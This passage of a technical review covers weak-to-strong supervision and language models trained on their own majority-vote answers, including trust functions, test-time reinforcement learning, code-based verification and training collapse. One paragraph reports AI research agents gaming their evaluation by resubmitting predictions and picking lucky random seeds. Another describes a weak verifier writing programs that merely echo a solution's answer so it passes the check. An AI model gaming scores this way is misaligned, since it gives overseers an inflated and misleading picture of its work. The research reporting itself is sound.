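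Zeinalpour and Najafi found a second case when they gave the student more features than the teacher. If the student had fewer features than labels, extra labels helped, and the student outperformed the teacher once it had enough features. They also cite a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually shrank the student's gain over the teacher toward zero, even when the two models differed greatly in size. That finding and the falling accuracy in Burns and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that the effect is not limited to simple models.

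### Learning which labels to trust

If a student inherits only some errors, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two possible worlds. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether its features can express the largest part of the supervisors' error.

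Unlabeled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help or hurt. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two possible truths are consistent with exactly the same inputs and supervisor predictions. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 under one and raises it by 1 under the other. Human labels can settle the question, and they show that the number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors the student can choose between, not on how many features it has.

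Uzunoğlu and colleagues use human labels to learn when a weak label is reliable. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal state at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on a different set of questions with known answers. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The first student's teacher was OLMo2-1B, which scored 43.1%. The other two students' teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6%.

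| How the researchers chose the weak labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.8% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| At random | 74.7% | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Highest teacher confidence | 75.1% | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| Highest confidence, after five examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 80.0% | 87.1% |
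| True labels instead of weak ones | 81.2% | 80.6% | 87.0% |

Selecting labels by the teacher's confidence alone was hardly better than selecting them at random, but selecting them with the trust function worked nearly as well as using true labels. Across the eight combinations of teacher and student, results with the trust function were statistically indistinguishable from those with true labels in five and better in one. Like the parser's reranker, the trust function judges the labels without training on them. It worked on new question sets in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

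In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Two of the researchers, working at Anthropic, first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

Several of the agents' methods are versions of ideas described earlier. One was a curriculum that trained for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68. Another used the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agreed to estimate how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, and corrected the labels accordingly. It repeated the estimate twice with the student's improved predictions and reached a PGR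 of 0.78.

These scores are probably inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true labels without limit, and the researchers caught them picking random seeds that happened to score well. When the researchers applied two of the discovered methods to mathematics and programming tasks, one worked on both and the other failed on programming, where the strong model's initial predictions were much weaker. They also tried the label-correcting method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

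## Language models trained on their own majority answers, 2025–2026

A student model copies its supervisor's errors most easily when the two are the same model. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on their own labels for questions without known answers, mostly in mathematics. A model can reach the same final answer through many different solutions, so the probability of a single solution is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. Researchers instead sample many solutions to each question and use the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.

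### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more probable when they earn a reward. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer, but here it depends on a vote:

1. Sample many solutions, for example 64, to an unlabeled test question.
2. Make the most common final answer the pseudo-label.
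3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights so that the rewarded solutions become more probable, then repeat with the updated model.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues compiled results for five small models in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using the original figures where they existed and rerunning the method where they didn't. The table shows accuracy before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions for school students, and AIME is the harder of the two. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

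| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.2% → 3.5% | 0.6% → 28.6% | 7.7% → 63.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.0% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 71.7% | 50.4% → 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% → 7.5% | 4.2% → 16.9% | 4.4% → 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |

These gains are very large for training without human labels. Some of them probably come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer in the expected form, since a model whose score rises from 0.6% to 28.6% is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from its own output.

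Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes that label its data, and that it comes close to a model trained on the true answers. Later tests only partly supported the first claim. Before training, taking the most common of 16 answers from Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B gave 65.0% on MATH-500 and 19.2% on the harder AIME 2024. The trained model beat that vote on MATH-500, with 73.0%, but not on AIME 2024, with 15.8%.

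Training a model on its own majority answers requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. This can be true at 10% accuracy if the wrong answers are scattered, so the method has no fixed minimum starting accuracy. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 25.9% to 95.0%. On the hardest, it started at a similar 22.3% but reached only 47.0%, presumably because its wrong answers agreed with each other more often.

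### A vote that the wrong answer wins

Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a question end in the same wrong answer, 35% end in the right one, and the other 25% are spread over ten more answers. In a sample of 64, the wrong answer wins the vote about two times in three.

Suppose the model has one score per answer. The gradient of the expected reward then changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the wrong answer has probability 0.40, the right answer has probability 0.35, and the wrong answer wins the majority vote, the average reward is 0.40. The wrong answer's score rises by 0.40 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.24, and the right answer's score falls by 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. The table shows three such steps.

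| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers | Chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 68% |
| After one step | 48% | 29% | 23% | 96% |
| After two steps | 56% | 23% | 21% | 99.9% |
| After three steps | 64% | 18% | 18% | nearly 100% |

If the right answer had won the first vote, one step would have raised its share to 42% and put it ahead. So when two answers are close, sampling luck can decide which one the model learns. Real updates are much smaller, so the model goes through many votes while the shares are still close. But the wrong answer wins twice as many of those votes as the right one, so it gains on average. Real training also covers many questions at once, and learning from the others can push the model back toward the right answer.

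Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. With 16 answers per question from Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the majority answer was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 questions, 51% of AMC questions and 81% of AIME 2024 questions.

Voting can also make a model worse overall. Liao and colleagues tested puzzles about two characters, each either a knight who always tells the truth or a knave who always lies. Training on majority answers lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong solutions can't be spread over as many different answers as they are in mathematics.

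### Checking answers by running code

Liao and colleagues' remedy is to give more votes to solutions that pass a check. A second language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program for each sampled solution, and a Python interpreter runs it. A solution counts as several votes (five in the best-performing setting) if its final answer matches the program's output, and as one vote otherwise.

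In the example, 64 samples contain about 26 solutions with the leading wrong answer and 22 with the right one. Suppose 12 of the 22 right solutions and 5 of the 26 wrong ones pass the check. The right answer then gets 10 + 12 × 5 = 70 votes and the wrong one gets 21 + 5 × 5 = 46, so the label is correct. If 3 of the remaining 16 solutions also pass, the verifier has judged only 72% of the solutions correctly, close to the real verifier's 73.2%. Counting only the verified solutions worked less reliably because many right solutions fail the check.

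The check outperformed plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set, although several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or one and a half more correct answers on a 30-question test. On the knight-and-knave puzzles, where a logic solver did the checking, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

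Running the code mattered more than the verifier's own ability. The verifier scored only 1.7% on AIME 2024 when solving the problems itself. The trained model reached 20.8% when the verifier ran code to judge solutions and 18.3% when it did not. Like the reranker in parsing, the interpreter supplies evidence that does not come from the model's own distribution of answers. Voting was less accurate when the trained model called the interpreter inside its own solutions than when it did not. Liao and colleagues attribute this to coding mistakes mixing with reasoning mistakes.

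A weak verifier removes the benefit. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote a program that printed the solution's own answer, which passed the check, and many of its other programs failed to run. A model trained with this verifier averaged 14.3% across the three test sets, compared with 15.7% for plain voting.

Verification also leaves most wrong majority answers unchanged. It changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, where the majority is wrong most often. Extra votes can only promote an answer the model has already produced, and on the hardest questions the model may never produce the right one. Verification also works only on questions whose answers a program can test.

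Many other methods try to make the vote more reliable, for example by filtering out uncertain questions. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of them still rely on how often the model generates an answer. That paper studies questions with several correct answers, where rewarding only the most common one teaches the model to avoid the others.

### Wrong votes as the cause of falling accuracy

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested them on other problems. When the models trained on their own majority answers, their accuracy rose at first, then fell rapidly. The researchers call this training collapse, although it is a loss of accuracy and not the collapse into a single class seen in image classifiers. The pseudo-labels were already becoming less accurate before the sharp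 drop.

To find the cause, they repeated the training but excluded every question whose majority answer was wrong, and training stayed stable. Because the two runs differ only in whether the wrong labels were used, this is unusually direct evidence that the model's own labeling errors cause the damage. The method can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the true answers.

#### Which wrong labels do the most harm

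Wang and colleagues then asked which true answers are worth paying for. Their training method samples eight solutions per question and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the mean of the eight rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable. The researchers measure the harm of a wrong label by the distance between the eight advantages it produces and the eight that the true answer would produce.

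Suppose four of the eight solutions end in the same wrong answer, three in the right one and one in something else. With the vote as the label, the four solutions that share the wrong answer each have an advantage of +1 and the rest have −1. With the true answer as the label, the three right solutions each have +1.29 and the rest have −0.77. The distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.33, and the largest possible distance for eight solutions is 5.66. In the simplest case that Wang and colleagues analyze, the cosine of the angle between the two resulting updates is 1 − 5.33²/16 ≈ −0.77, so training on the wrong label moves the model in a mostly opposite direction to training on the true answer.

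If none of the eight solutions had been right, the distance would have been only 2.83. A wrong vote therefore does the most harm on questions the model can often solve, where it penalizes correct solutions. If all eight solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training, so it neither reinforces nor corrects a shared mistake.

#### Spending a small labeling budget

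Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict the distance from the language model's internal state, the distribution of its answers and the length of its solutions. One network estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the questions with the highest estimates keep their pseudo-labels. The other predicts how much harm the pseudo-labels would do for the remaining questions, and those with the highest predictions get true answers, up to 20% of all questions. The method drops the rest. For the two larger models, 25% of the questions kept a pseudo-label, so the method dropped more than half of the questions.

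The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics test sets.

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for the most harmful 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The full method, with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
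| True answers for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true answers for a random fifth of the questions brought no gain, because the wrong majority answers to the other four fifths stayed in the training set. Training on the labeled fifth alone worked better than training on it with the majority answers. The method in the fourth row selected questions by their actual harm, which the full method can only estimate. The full method still did better because it also dropped the doubtful majority answers.

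With 20% true answers, the method closed 55% of the gap between training on majority answers and training on full labels for the 4B model, and 88% for the 8B model. These figures probably understate how far accuracy fell in the unstable runs, because the stated goal was the best performance at any point in training. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and used only mathematics and logic puzzles.

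### More confidence without more knowledge

A model's confidence can become less trustworthy while its accuracy stays the same. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied a self-training loop without voting or rewards. In each of five rounds, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers for two epochs. The researchers tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

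Over five rounds, the model's accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence became less reliable. Its average confidence was 96.3% before training, far above its accuracy, so the researchers first calibrated it by temperature scaling. By the end, the same scaling left its confidence 4.9 points above its accuracy. Among the 20% of answers in which it was most confident, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A confidence threshold would therefore have accepted more mistakes after each round.

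This growing confidence is not inevitable. In the earlier cat example, sampled labels raise the dog score by 0.40 in 60% of draws and lower it by 0.60 in the other 40%, so the changes cancel on average. The same holds for a language model that trains on exact samples of its own text. Sumit and colleagues' loop differed from this ideal in two ways:

- It fitted each answer twice, which pulls the model toward that one answer instead of toward its full distribution. This caused most of the sharpening.
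- It sampled only from the most probable words that together make up 95% of the probability. When one word already had at least 95%, the model always chose it. This applied to 73% of words in the first round and 90% after the fifth.

In a single run with both changes, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, whereas it had fallen by 60% in the standard loop. Majority voting departs much further from exact sampling because it rewards only the most common answer.

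Rescaling the model's confidence after each round removed most of the miscalibration, and choosing the scale required no labels, but rescaling could not make the most confident answers reliable again. Training on two different answers per question improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but left the model underconfident. In a single run, keeping only the most confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than keeping a random half. These results cover one small model, and most of the differences are small.

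### Wrong votes that did no measurable harm

Tong and Gong (2026), in *MILES*, found a case where wrong majority answers made no detectable difference. Their system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and builds a memory of short instructions for single reasoning steps, such as simplifying an equation by substitution. Small networks learn when each instruction is useful by training on questions where the model's sampled answers mostly agree, with the majority answer as the label. The system then uses the instructions on questions where the answers disagree.

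GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed on 17 of the 30 questions of AIME 2025, and the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 17 (76.5%). The system's accuracy was 60.3% when the networks trained on all 17 questions and 60.0% when they trained only on the 13 with correct labels. The 95% confidence intervals extended more than a percentage point in each direction.

Wrong pseudo-labels can do less damage in this setting than in the others because the unchanged language model casts every vote. A mistake that the small networks learn can't influence later pseudo-labels and reinforce itself. Tong and Gong also point out that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain useful steps. Raters who did not know which answers were right scored the correctness of individual steps from 0 to 2. Steps from questions with confidently wrong answers averaged 1.40, compared with 1.85 for those with confidently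 right answers. Four mislabeled questions are too few to show much, however, and Tong and Gong caution that agreement may not indicate correctness when the language model is weak.

### Model collapse is a different problem

People often confuse confirmation bias with model collapse, in which generative models trained on generated data lose rare content. Sumit and colleagues describe collapse as a narrowing of the learned distribution over several rounds of training, which eventually lowers task performance too.

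Model collapse can happen even when every sentence in the training data is true. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts mentions a rare bird, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. If so, the next model may never write about it, and neither will models trained on its output. By contrast, when a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35% of the time, training on the majority vote teaches it the wrong answer, and this can happen without the model forgetting anything else.

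Narrowing is even useful in majority voting when the majority is right, because it removes wrong answers. The remedies also differ. Research on model collapse recommends keeping real data in the training set, but giving Wang and colleagues' models the true answers to a random fifth of the questions did not stop them from learning wrong majority answers. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof that filtering generated data by the model's confidence prevents model collapse under certain conditions, but confident wrong answers would pass such a filter.
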